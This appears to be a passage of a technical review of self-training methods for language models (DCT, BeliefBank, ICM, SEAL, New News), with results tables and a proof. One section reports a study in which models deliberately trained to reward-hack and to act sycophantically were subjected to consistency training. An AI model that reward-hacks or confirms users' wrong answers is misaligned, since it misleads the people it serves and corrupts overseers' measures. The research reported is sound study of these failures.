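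Repeating an implication can also change the outcome, because DCT multiplies the probabilities as if the judgements were independent. If the seed has a probability of 0.9 and a single implication has 0.3, the ratio is about 3.9 and DCT keeps the seed. If the model writes the same implication in three different wordings and gives each 0.3, the ratio drops to about 0.7 and DCT rejects the seed.

The constraint also links each statement only to its seed. DCT evaluates each seed's set separately, so it can label two implications true even if they contradict each other, and it can do the same with two conflicting seeds.

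### When the seed is fixed as true

If the seed comes from a trusted source or a user, DCT sets $t_i = 1$ in advance. Every implication must then be true and every contradiction false, so only one assignment is consistent, the one in the second row of the table. The second limit is that DCT chooses this assignment however improbable it is. If the seed were "Chauncey Billups was born in Finland" and the model gave it a probability of 1%, DCT would still accept it.

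Akyürek and colleagues write that in this case the evaluation discards statements that are inconsistent with the seed. In the formula, these are the statements from the contradiction prompt. Only the double-check can remove implications that are false or don't follow from the seed. They report the double-check as a separate variant in the CREAK experiments but not in those on inserted facts or reversals, where the model apparently trained on every implication it wrote. In their hand check, a sizeable minority of the statements written from inserted facts were implausible.

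Ignoring the model's probabilities is the right choice for inserted facts, because filtering by them would remove the statements that the user wants the model to learn. For example, a model that still gives Boris Johnson as prime minister should assign a low probability to the statement that the prime minister's wife is Akshata Murty. The statement needs to follow from the edit, which the double-check tests.

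The case for ignoring the probabilities is weaker when the seeds are true statements from a reference work. A low probability is then a useful warning that an inference has gone wrong, but DCT doesn't use it.

### Systems that reasoned this way without training

The consistency evaluation adapts an earlier technique for correcting a model's answers without changing its weights. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked a question-answering model thousands of yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants and stored the answers. They also supplied 2,612 rules, such as that dogs have tails and that nothing is both a bird and a fish. They set a penalty for changing an answer, which grew with the model's confidence in it, and another for breaking a rule. A solver then searched for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty, a problem known as weighted MaxSAT.

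For instance, the model had output that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Dropping "plant" would have contradicted its statement that a pine is a tree, so the solver dropped "vertebrate". Over all the questions, F1 (a score that penalises both missing true statements and accepting false ones) rose from 69.3 to 85.8.

In BeliefBank, unlike DCT, other beliefs could support a statement. The researchers added weak backward rules to "discourage the trivial solution that everything is false". One such rule was that something with a tail is a dog, a cat or one of several other animals. But support can also introduce errors. For example, the model correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the solver reversed this because rats catch mice and have tails.

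BeliefBank depended on rules that people had supplied. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, replaced them with a second model trained to recognise whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. They noticed that, much as in the first limit above, a few false entailed statements can count too heavily against a belief even when most of what it entails is true. Their correction gives extra weight to labels that make both the belief and the entailed statement true. On the BeliefBank questions, the correction raised F1 from 0.886 to 0.931 for the larger of two question-answering models, but only from 0.909 to 0.914 for the smaller. In one test with questions about images, it slightly lowered accuracy.

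Generating reasons for a statement, instead of consequences, is another way to let evidence count in its favour. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 explain why a statement might be true and why it might be false, and then explain those explanations in the same way. A reason supports the statement if it implies the statement and the model rates it as true. They kept a line of explanation only if the model rated its final claim true and that claim's negation false, or the reverse. Llama-2-70B's answers about the albatross would have failed this test.

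*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduced REFLEX, a system that also works backwards from possible answers to reasons for them. REFLEX gives each inference its own confidence, so the solver can reject a bad inference instead of a belief. It could therefore reject the false step from "fruit" to "apple", which DCT treats as logically certain once it has passed the double-check.

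REFLEX also shows that consistency can improve with little change in accuracy. On three sets of science questions, the consistency of the model's beliefs rose from 86–88% to about 96%, while accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. The researchers examined 50 wrong answers and found that in about 30% of them a false belief had gone uncorrected. In one case, as in the Hawking example, the model assigned high confidence to the claims that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water, so the solver changed a correct judgement about deltas to an incorrect one. As future work, the researchers suggested updating the model itself with the corrected beliefs, for instance by fine-tuning, which is roughly what DCT does.

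The label search by Wen and colleagues drops the assumption that the judgements are independent, because it scores each label in the light of all the others:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - \mathcal{I}(D).$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, $D$ is the whole labelled set, $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts the contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Under this formula, agreement with other labels can raise a label's score, which DCT's product does not allow. However, this method finds only distinctions the model already treats as important. When the researchers secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance.

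### Probabilities and longer chains

Akyürek and colleagues propose a probabilistic version of DCT that would compute how likely each statement is to be true across all the consistent assignments, instead of choosing the single best assignment. Calanzone and colleagues do something similar during training. They multiply the probabilities as DCT does, add up the products for all assignments that satisfy a rule, and train the model to increase the total. In the country music example, the five consistent rows add up to 0.436, and training would push the total towards 1. However, Calanzone and colleagues take their facts and rules from outside the model, so their method doesn't have to decide whether a seed is true.

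Using probabilities would preserve the difference between a near-certain statement and one that barely passes, but it would not remove the first limit if the constraint stayed the same. For Zendaya, the consistent rows with a false seed add up to 0.4, so the seed's probability would be 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.4), or about 0.52, down from 0.6. Even an implication to which the model assigns a probability of 0.9 would slightly lower the seed's probability, because a false seed is consistent with its implications being either true or false. For true implications to raise a seed's probability, the method would need a different constraint, such as BeliefBank's backward rules.

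Akyürek and colleagues also propose a multi-hop version, in which the model would evaluate implications of implications together with the direct ones. This could expose conflicts that the direct implications alone would miss, but each extra step would depend on the one before it. If 82% of inferences are valid, as in the sample after the double-check, and errors are independent, then a two-step chain is fully valid about 67% of the time and a three-step chain about 55%.

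## Improving a model from its own claims, without labels

DCT can run without any outside facts if the model also writes the seeds. Akyürek and colleagues tested this on CREAK, the benchmark of true and false claims about entities, by measuring how often Llama-2-7B labelled a claim correctly. The percentages are for a 2023 model, but the comparisons between versions of the method help explain where the gains come from.

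### Training on 93 claims of its own

The researchers prompted the model ten times to list ten factual claims, using a fairly high temperature (0.9) for variety, and removed duplicates. The model then wrote implications and contradictions of the remaining 93 claims, called seeds, and the consistency evaluation labelled them all. In fact-checking, the model can also train on rejected statements as examples of false claims. A reduced version, "seeds only", skipped the implications and contradictions and relied on the model's own estimate of whether each seed was true.

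| Method | Generated statements | Accuracy (mean and spread over three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with four labelled examples, no training | none | 71.7% ± 0.0 |
| Seeds only | 93 | 80.0% ± 4.6 |
| Full DCT without consistency evaluation | 586 | 77.5% ± 2.8 |
| Full DCT | 586 | 83.5% ± 3.0 |
| Full DCT with double-check | 313 | 83.7% ± 2.2 |

The seeds-only version gained 8.3 points, about 70% of the 11.8 that full DCT gained. The remaining 3.5 points may be due to chance, since the difference is smaller than the spread of the seeds-only runs, and Akyürek and colleagues found no significant difference between seeds only and the best result. They write only that the full method "may outperform" the reduced ones.

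There is better evidence that the consistency evaluation helps. Removing it lowered accuracy by six points, to slightly below the seeds-only result. So the implications and contradictions did not help unless the model sorted them first, and even then they may have added little.

The large gain from 93 claims is surprising, since the model already had this knowledge and few of the claims can have been about the same things as the test. A plausible explanation is that the training mostly taught the model how to do the task, including how readily to answer "true", rather than new facts.

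### Contradictory pairs

A second test gives some support to this explanation. CREAK includes a contrast set of 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that Zendaya was raised in the US and that she was raised in Scotland. Akyürek and colleagues report how often the model called both claims true, how often it got both right, and its overall accuracy. The other two columns follow by arithmetic, because a pair with the same verdict twice is always half right:

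$$\text{accuracy} = \text{both right} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{both called true} + \text{both called false}).$$

| Method | Both called true | Both called false | Both right | Both wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% | 10.4% | 63.2% |
| Seeds only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% | 3.2% | 72.2% |
| DCT, contradictions only | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% | 3.6% | 72.0% |
| Full DCT | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% | 3.6% | 73.0% |

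The share of pairs in which the model called both claims true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. Akyürek and colleagues present this as a gain in coherence, and it is one, because the two claims can't both be true. But the share in which the model called both claims false rose from 18.4% to 27.6%. Calling both false isn't necessarily incoherent, since someone could have grown up in neither country, but one of the two answers is still wrong. Overall, the model answered "true" 58% of the time before training and 46% afterwards. Some of the apparent gain in coherence therefore probably comes from the model answering "false" more often, rather than from detecting that the two claims conflict. The version trained only with contradictions called both claims true least often, but it answered "true" just 38% of the time and was no more accurate than the seeds-only version.

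The model also got better at telling the claims apart. When it gave the two claims different verdicts, it was right 78% of the time before training, 93% after full DCT, and 94% after training with seeds only. Out of 250 pairs, the model called both claims true in three fewer after full DCT than after training with seeds only, and got both right in five more.

### Adding labels, or the test claims themselves

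Akyürek and colleagues also ran DCT with a little human supervision. They took 20 labelled claims from CREAK's training set and used the true ones as seeds. In a "transductive" version, they gave the model the 1,371 test claims before training, but no labels. For each claim, the model wrote related statements that it treated as correct, and then wrote implications and contradictions of those statements.

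| Setting | Method | Generated statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 labelled claims | Ordinary fine-tuning | none | 77.2% ± 5.4 |
| 20 labelled claims | DCT | 40 | 80.6% ± 3.1 |
| 20 labelled claims | DCT with double-check | 14 | 81.7% ± 1.9 |
| 20 labelled claims | DCT plus the 586 unsupervised statements | 586 | 84.9% ± 0.9 |
| Transductive | Reasoning at test time, no training | 14,342 | 77.7% ± 0.4 |
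| Transductive | Related facts only | 6,026 | 84.5% ± 0.5 |
| Transductive | Related facts, implications and contradictions | 28,711 | 80.3% ± 0.4 |
| Transductive | The same with double-check | 14,342 | 85.5% ± 0.1 |

The 20 human labels made little difference. Fine-tuning on them gave a lower score than training on the model's own seeds, and combining both sources gave 84.9%, 1.4 points more than DCT without labels. All these gaps are within the spread across runs.

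The transductive runs varied much less, so their differences are more reliable. Adding unchecked implications and contradictions to the related facts reduced accuracy from 84.5% to 80.3%. With the double-check, accuracy was 85.5%, only one point higher than with the related facts alone. The drop is the best evidence in the CREAK experiments that bad inferences do harm, and DCT's standard consistency evaluation evidently did not prevent it. The small hand-checked sample could not establish that the double-check works, but the recovery in accuracy is evidence that it does.

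The test-time method labeled each test claim using the consistency evaluation, without training the model. It used the same number of statements as the double-checked version, and probably the same ones, but scored 7.8 points lower. So training on the statements gave a benefit beyond reasoning over them alone.

Transductive scores are not directly comparable with the others, because the model sees the test claims, without their labels, before it is tested on them. In the prompt's worked example, the claim is that Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were the first humans to land on Mars, and one of the related facts is that they were the first to land on the Moon. A model that follows this example will sometimes write a correction of a claim it will later judge.

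### When self-training is guaranteed to help

Akyürek and colleagues also proved, for a simplified form of DCT, that a model can improve its answer to a question by training on its own output if two conditions hold. In this form, the model writes a seed question $q_0$ and an answer $a_0$. With these in the prompt, it writes and answers another question $q$. It does this arbitrarily many times, then trains to convergence on the results without evaluating their consistency.

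Let $a^*$ be the correct answer to $q$ and $a_0^*$ the correct answer to $q_0$. Proposition 1 assumes that, for some number $p^*$:

1. $p(a_0^* \mid q, q_0) \ge p^*$ for every seed question $q_0$. In other words, when a seed has led to the question $q$, the seed's answer was correct with probability at least $p^*$.
2. $\mathbb{E}_{q_0 \mid q}\, p_{\mathrm{LM}}(a^* \mid q, q_0, a_0^*) \ge p_{\mathrm{LM}}(a^* \mid q)/p^*$. On average, seeing a correct answer to a related question multiplies the model's chance of answering $q$ correctly by at least $1/p^*$.

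The conclusion is that $p_{\mathrm{DCT}}(a^* \mid q) > p_{\mathrm{LM}}(a^* \mid q)$, so the model is more likely to answer $q$ correctly after training. The proof has four steps.

1. A model trained to convergence gives each answer as often as it appeared in the generated data. Its chance of being right is therefore an average over all the seeds that led to $q$:
$$p_{\mathrm{DCT}}(a^* \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_{(q_0, a_0) \mid q}\big[p_{\mathrm{LM}}(a^* \mid q, q_0, a_0)\big].$$
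2. Some of these seeds have a correct answer and others a wrong one. Write $r(q_0)$ for the probability in the first condition, that the seed's answer was correct, and $h(q_0)$ for the probability averaged in the second, that the model answers $q$ correctly after a correct seed. No probability is negative, so leaving out the wrong seeds can only lower the total:
$$p_{\mathrm{DCT}}(a^* \mid q) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q_0 \mid q}\big[r(q_0)\, h(q_0)\big].$$
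3. By the first condition, $r(q_0)$ is at least $p^*$, so the total is at least $p^*\, \mathbb{E}_{q_0 \mid q}[h(q_0)]$.
4. By the second condition, this is at least $p^* \times p_{\mathrm{LM}}(a^* \mid q)/p^* = p_{\mathrm{LM}}(a^* \mid q)$.

(Strictly, these steps show only that the model does not get worse. For an improvement, the second condition must hold with a little to spare, or the model must sometimes answer $q$ correctly after a wrong seed.)

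Suppose that a seed is correct with probability $p^* = 0.8$ and the model answers $q$ correctly half the time. The proof guarantees an improvement only if a correct seed raises the model's accuracy on $q$ above 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If a correct seed raises it to 0.75, accuracy after training is at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The true figure may be higher, because the proof counts every case with a wrong seed as a failure. If the model still answers $q$ correctly 30% of the time after a wrong seed, its accuracy after training is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.66.

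The guarantee can't apply to questions that the model already answers correctly with probability above $p^*$. With $p^* = 0.8$ and a starting accuracy of 0.9, a correct related answer would have to raise accuracy to 1.125, which is impossible. Training can make the model less accurate on such questions. For example, if accuracy is 0.95 after a correct related answer and 0.4 after a wrong one, training lowers it from 0.9 to 0.84.

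The first condition is also harder to meet than it looks, because it concerns only the seeds that led to $q$. Suppose that, when asked where Stephen Hawking was born, the model answers correctly 80% of the time and otherwise says Russia. It might then ask whether Hawking held a Russian passport after 20% of the wrong answers but only 1% of the correct ones. When that question comes up, the seed's answer is correct with probability 0.008/(0.008 + 0.04), or about 17%. So for some questions, a model that is usually right can still train mostly on the consequences of its mistakes.

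The proposition also does not explain the benefit of the consistency evaluation, which the simplified method omits. In the CREAK experiments, the version closest to the simplified method scored 77.5%. That is better than prompting, which is consistent with the proposition, but the proposition does not explain the full method's further gain of six points.

Checking the first condition requires knowing the correct answer to the seed question, and checking the second requires knowing the correct answers to both questions. With labels for a sample of questions, a researcher could estimate the averages, but the first condition has to hold for every seed question that might lead to $q$. The proposition shows how a model could learn from itself without outside help, but a user without labels can't use it to determine whether this will happen.

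### Labels that predict one another

The search by Wen and colleagues for labels that predict and don't contradict one another is called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). Unlike DCT, it writes no new statements, only labels for a fixed set of examples. It works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, put the labelled ones in the prompt, and take the label that the model finds most probable.
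3. If the new label conflicts with an old one under a simple logical rule, such as that two different answers to a sum can't both be right, try the consistent combinations for the pair and keep the one with the best total score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by an amount $d$, keep it with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on.

The last rule comes from simulated annealing, a standard search technique, and helps the search escape a poor early choice. The search can also revisit examples, so it may correct its earlier labels. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one task dropped only moderately. The logical rules matter more on some tasks than on others. When the task was to compare two replies to a user, the search without these rules almost always gave every example the same label, which made the labels perfectly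 predictable but useless.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels, using the 8-billion-parameter model for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter one for the other tasks.

| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
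| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |

The reference labels were the correct answers for the first two tasks and single human judgements for the third. Without training or examples, the models did little better than chance.

ICM compared less well with good human labels when the model was stronger. Wen and colleagues trained reward models, which score an assistant's replies, on 5,000 comparisons. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM labels were slightly better than human ones, and Anthropic reported a similar advantage in its summary of an earlier version of the work. Human labels were better on average with Claude 4 Sonnet. The gap was clearest on two difficult test sets, where the model with human labels scored 66% and most of the others were near chance. The researchers still expect ICM to work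 better than human labels once models are far better than people at a task, which is reasonable if the model already makes the relevant distinctions readily.

### What later work found

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which components of ICM mattered. They first put a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt, which closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels carry no information about the answers, so the examples must have helped by showing the model what kind of task it was doing. The seeds-only result on CREAK may have a similar cause.

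They then tried a simple loop that used the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next and applied a rule to remove contradictions. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap without ICM's compute-intensive search for labels that predict one another. When the training sets grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels gained roughly another ten points, but the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell almost to chance.

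Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished. Stopping at the peak would have given a good result, but finding the peak requires correct labels, which ICM users are assumed not to have.

Their most serious objection concerns TruthfulQA, where the consistency rule relied on the correct labels. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if both were actually true or both were actually false. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's government, and the answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all marked false. If the model labels Rome false, the rule makes it label the other three false too. TruthfulQA's questions are about common misconceptions, so it would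 otherwise have been the best evidence that ICM can overcome widespread false beliefs.

### When the model is consistently wrong

DCT can correct a false belief if it conflicts with other beliefs the model holds, but it marks a falsehood as true if the model also accepts its implications. ICM has more ways to revise a label, since every other label can count for or against it, but false labels can also support one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* argues that pretraining helps here, because a conspiracy theory may be coherent in itself but conflicts with much of the pretraining text, so it should score worse than the truth. This is plausible for fringe beliefs but less reassuring for misconceptions that are common in that text, and the paper leaves open whether the model's knowledge is enough to single out the truth.

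The effect of wrong labels depends largely on whether the errors have something in common. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied a related method in which a model answers a maths problem 16 times and training uses the most common answer as the label, rewarding the answers that match it. If 100 wrong labels push the weights in unrelated directions, their combined push is only about 10 times that of one label, but if they all push in the same direction, it is 100 times as large.

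The researchers tested this by corrupting correct rewards in two ways and comparing the resulting update with the uncorrupted one. A score of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative score means training pushes the model away from the right answers.

| Share of rewards corrupted | At random | By a shared rule about answer length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
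| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Estimates can slightly exceed 1 through sampling error. The majority vote's own errors behaved like the random ones, with a value of 0.997. Training also corrected some answers that the model usually got wrong. Of 66 hard test problems on which the most common answer was wrong, 13 had a correct most common answer after 20 steps of training on other problems, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Correct labels still gave a better model in the end. Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail on widely shared misconceptions, though they tested only mathematics.

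When a model is rewarded for matching its own majority answer, a wrong majority can produce more wrong rewards on true-or-false tasks such as CREAK than in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong majority and so correctly earned nothing. On a true-or-false question, all wrong answers are the same, so if the majority is wrong, every reward is wrong too.

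Some shared errors come from a feature that is more prominent to the model than truth. Canavan and colleagues added to each maths problem a statement that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most label-free methods by more than ten points, while extra punctuation lowered it by less than five. The researchers also mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the maths, so a user without labels would have no sign that anything was wrong. The ability to pick up features other than truth can also be useful. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) uses ICM to produce examples of a particular group's values.

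Training for consistency can also strengthen a fault that a model already shows consistently. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven such methods to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods usually weakened reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. But they reduced sycophancy, defined here as confirming a user's wrong answer, in only 25% of runs and usually made it worse. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how stable each behavior was. The sycophantic replies followed much the same template each time, while the reward hacking varied.

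As a control, they trained models on a single unselected answer to each prompt. This reduced reward hacking about as much as selecting the model's most confident answers did. It left sycophancy almost unchanged, whereas selecting the most confident answers increased it by 4.2 points. That increase was large in base models and close to zero in models already trained on human feedback. The results resemble the CREAK finding that seeds alone gave most of the gain, but they also show a risk, since selecting answers by the model's own judgement can favour the mistakes it is most confident in.

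A small number of human labels may prevent some of these failures if people choose the right examples to label. In one experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, labeling 20% of the problems kept majority-vote training from collapsing when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked problems at random.

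## How the kept statements are used in training

After the consistency evaluation, DCT fine-tunes the model on the statements that it labelled true. The objective is

$$\arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i,j} t_{ij} \log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(r_{ij}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $t_{ij}$ is the label of statement $r_{ij}$, 1 for true and 0 for false. This is ordinary fine-tuning with a switch on each statement. The zeros remove false statements from the sum, so the model doesn't train on them, but nothing pushes their probability down either. Akyürek and colleagues mention a contrastive version, which would train the model to give true statements a higher probability than false ones, but they leave it for later work.

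For fact-checking, DCT can also use false statements in training. If the model has rejected the claim that Meiji was the last Japanese emperor, DCT can write an example that asks the model to verify the claim and gives "False" as the answer. Since one label is sometimes much more common than the other, Akyürek and colleagues weighted the sampling to balance them.

For inserted facts and the multi-hop questions about them, the model turned each statement into a question, and the statement itself served as the answer. In one worked example from the prompt, the question is about the capital of the country Priyanka Chopra is from. The answer names the country, India, before giving its capital, so such pairs train the model to write out the intermediate step.

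### The settings

Akyürek and colleagues did not change all of Llama-2-7B's weights. They used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and add a small trainable correction:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. Training uses rank $r = 8$, so it adjusts about 66,000 numbers for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million. It also sets $\alpha$ to 32, which multiplies the correction by $\alpha / r = 4$.

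Training ran for 30 epochs (passes through the data) by default, 60 in experiments with 20 labelled claims, and one in the transductive setting, which had far more text. Each update used four examples and a learning rate of 0.0001, which was not tuned.

These settings make the earlier CREAK comparison between the full method and seeds only harder to interpret. At 30 epochs, 586 generated statements give about 4,400 updates, while 93 seeds give about 700. The full method's small lead could therefore be partly due to longer training, although the training loss had typically levelled off by epoch 30.

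### Why the layout of the text matters

In the DCT objective, each statement is a separate training example, without the seed in front of it. Two later studies suggest that this matters a great deal.

Lampinen and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on short articles of 4 to 20 sentences and compared three layouts. They kept an article whole, split it into one example per sentence, or split it cumulatively, so that the third example contained the first three sentences and so on. When the articles included generated restatements and inferences, splitting consistently helped, even after the researchers accounted for the amount of data and the number of updates. Without augmentation, splitting sometimes made the model worse. (One figure caption states the opposite, but the text is clear, and they left the articles whole in their main baseline because splitting impaired it.)

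Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, found a stronger effect. They taught Qwen 2.5 models invented news items by training on user questions and assistant answers about each item. Putting a short exchange containing the news before each question and answer almost eliminated the learning. This happened at every model size they tried, and also when they replaced the questions with paraphrases or implications. They call the effect contextual shadowing.

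Both groups give essentially the same explanation: text that the model can already predict from its context provides little training signal. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and the push on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. Suppose the news defines a new operation and the example asks for its value on 3 and 4. Without the definition in front, the model might give the right answer a probability of 0.05, for a push of 0.95. With the definition in front, it might give 0.95, and the push shrinks to 0.05. (These probabilities are invented.)

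Some of the remaining training signal also doesn't help on the test. If $n$ is the news, $q$ the question and $a$ the answer, training on the longer layout raises $p(a \mid n, q)$, but the test depends on $p(a \mid q)$. The model can raise the first probability by getting better at reading the definition, which it won't have at test time.

This would also explain why sentence splitting had mixed results. In an augmented article, the model can predict a later restatement from an earlier one, so separating them restores the training signal. In an ordinary article, most sentences state something new, and the surrounding text may help the model understand them.

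The distillation method of Padmanabhan and colleagues avoids contextual shadowing because only the teacher is given the new fact. Akyürek and colleagues used a variant of this method as a baseline. If the edit preceded the continuation during training, shadowing probably weakened that baseline.

Park and colleagues point out that scientific papers and textbooks normally define a term before using it. A model fine-tuned on a whole chapter might therefore learn less from the worked examples than one would expect from their number.

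### Paraphrases, implications and questions

The New News dataset has 75 news items, 15 in each of five domains, with five multiple-choice questions per item. Park and colleagues wrote almost all of it by hand. They had tried generating it with OpenAI's reasoning models, but the news was often too vague to support clear questions, and the questions tended either to make no sense without the news or to give away the answer.

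| Domain | Example of an item | What a question asks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The "addiplication" of x and y is (x + y) · y | The addiplication of 3 and 4 (28) |
| Coding | The numpy package now accepts "dim" as another name for "axis" | The output of a line of code that uses "dim" |
| Discoveries | An astrophysicist has found an extraterrestrial signal in Morse code | Whether we are alone in the universe |
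| Leaderboards | Andres Patel has run 100 metres in 9.50 seconds, a record | Who the fastest man over 100 metres is |
| Events | Donald Trump has launched a cryptocurrency | Whether a president could plausibly do so |

Most questions include a wrong option that a model is likely to choose if it hasn't learned the news, such as Usain Bolt in a question about the 100 metres.

The researchers tested six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The two smallest often failed even with the news in the prompt. The others did well with the news in the prompt but poorly after plain fine-tuning on conversations in which a user asks about the topic and the assistant replies with the news in one of several set phrases.

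They then had each model write its own training data from the news in three ways:

- For paraphrases, the model restated the item ten times in one conversation, so that it could see its earlier versions and vary the next one.
- For implications, it reasoned about what followed from the item.
- For self-written questions, it wrote questions related to the item, then answered them in a separate conversation with the news in the prompt.

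Each method produced 1,024 training conversations per item, which is a lot of text for a single sentence of news.

Paraphrases did not help the 14-billion-parameter model, but implications and self-written questions both clearly did. Questions worked best and most reliably. In mathematics and coding, they brought the larger models close to the accuracy those models reached with the news in the prompt. Gains were smaller in the other three domains.

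Some of the advantage of questions may come from their format, since the test also consists of questions. Akyürek and colleagues turned implications into question-answer pairs for a similar reason. But a model that writes questions about addiplication will also tend to write worked cases, each of which follows from the definition.

DCT uses the same model to write and to learn, so its results can't show which of the two jobs limits the method. Park and colleagues separated them by training each of six models on the questions written by each of the six, for 36 combinations, and averaging accuracy over mathematics and coding. Training succeeded only when the writer and the learner were each good enough, and extra ability in one did not make up for a lack in the other. A strong model trained on a weak model's questions could still surpass the weak model. So a better writer should help a capable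 model whose own questions are poor, but it won't be enough for a learner that is too small.

In mathematics, models with at least 3 billion parameters reached similar accuracy for the same amount of training computation. Larger models use more computation per example, so they reached that accuracy with fewer examples. Park and colleagues describe this as preliminary evidence of a scaling law, and it comes from only one domain.

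In most runs, including those with plain fine-tuning, the model got worse at answering with the news in the prompt as it got better at answering without it. Longer training often reversed this decline. The researchers suspect that too much exposure to the news damages the mechanism for reading it from context, but their experiments did not identify the cause. If the effect is general, it would be a nuisance for DCT, because DCT relies on in-context reasoning to write implications, and a second round would have to use the model trained in the first.

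### Rewarding implications that improve later answers

DCT keeps a statement if the model judges it to be true. SEAL, the method from *Self-Adapting Language Models*, instead keeps a list of implications if training on the list makes the model better at answering questions. It has two loops. The inner loop updates a copy of the model on one list, and the outer loop trains the model to write better lists:

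1. Show the model a passage and sample five lists of implications.
2. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on each list, then ask the copy questions about the passage without showing it the passage. Do this three times per list and average the scores.
3. Keep the best of the five lists.
4. After 50 passages, fine-tune the original model to write the 50 kept lists when it sees the corresponding passages.

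Write $C_i$ for a passage, $S_{ij}$ for a list written from it, and $\rho_{ij}$ for the reward, 1 if the list is kept and 0 otherwise. Step 4 then amounts to maximising

$$\sum_{i,j} \rho_{ij} \log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(S_{ij} \mid C_i).$$

This objective has the same form as DCT's, with a reward in place of the truth label. The important difference is that it conditions on $C_i$, so SEAL's outer loop teaches the model how to write about a passage it can see, whereas DCT teaches it what the statements contain. SEAL teaches content in the inner loop, in copies of the model that it then discards.

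The researchers tried more standard reinforcement learning algorithms, but training was unstable. Even this simple version needs a lot of compute. One round requires fine-tuning 750 copies of the model and takes about six hours on two Nvidia H100 processors.

The SEAL experiments used Qwen 2.5-7B and SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions written by people. The test covered 200 new passages and 974 questions, which the model had to answer without seeing the passages. In one setting the model trained on a single passage at a time, and in the other it trained on all 200 together.

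| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's own implications after two rounds of reward training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely improved the score, but adding the model's own implications raised it by six points or more. With one passage at a time, reward training let a 7-billion-parameter model write implications about as useful as those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Their scores differed by only 0.7 points, or about seven questions, which is too little to call either one better.

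GPT-4.1's implications lost their advantage in the 200-passage setting, and the researchers don't explain why. They split each list into separate lines for single passages but kept each list whole for 200 passages. They attribute the lower score after reward training to interference between updates, but given the results on sentence splitting, the undivided lists may also have contributed.

The choice of prompt mattered as much as the reward. In a further test with single passages, the researchers compared five prompts.

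| What the prompt asks for | Before reward training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| A long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| The passage rewritten in a few different ways | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| The passage rewritten as questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

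Adding the word "long" to the prompt raised accuracy by 9.6 points, more than two rounds of reward training did. The researchers had noticed that reward training seemed to lengthen the lists, so it probably helped partly by making the model write more. That can't be the only reason it helped, because it also improved results with the longer prompts. The paper says reward training added roughly 6 to 11 points for every prompt, but the gain for the long list was 2.5. Adam Zweiger, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they hoped the model would learn to make "the best kind of study sheet", with the right length and variety.

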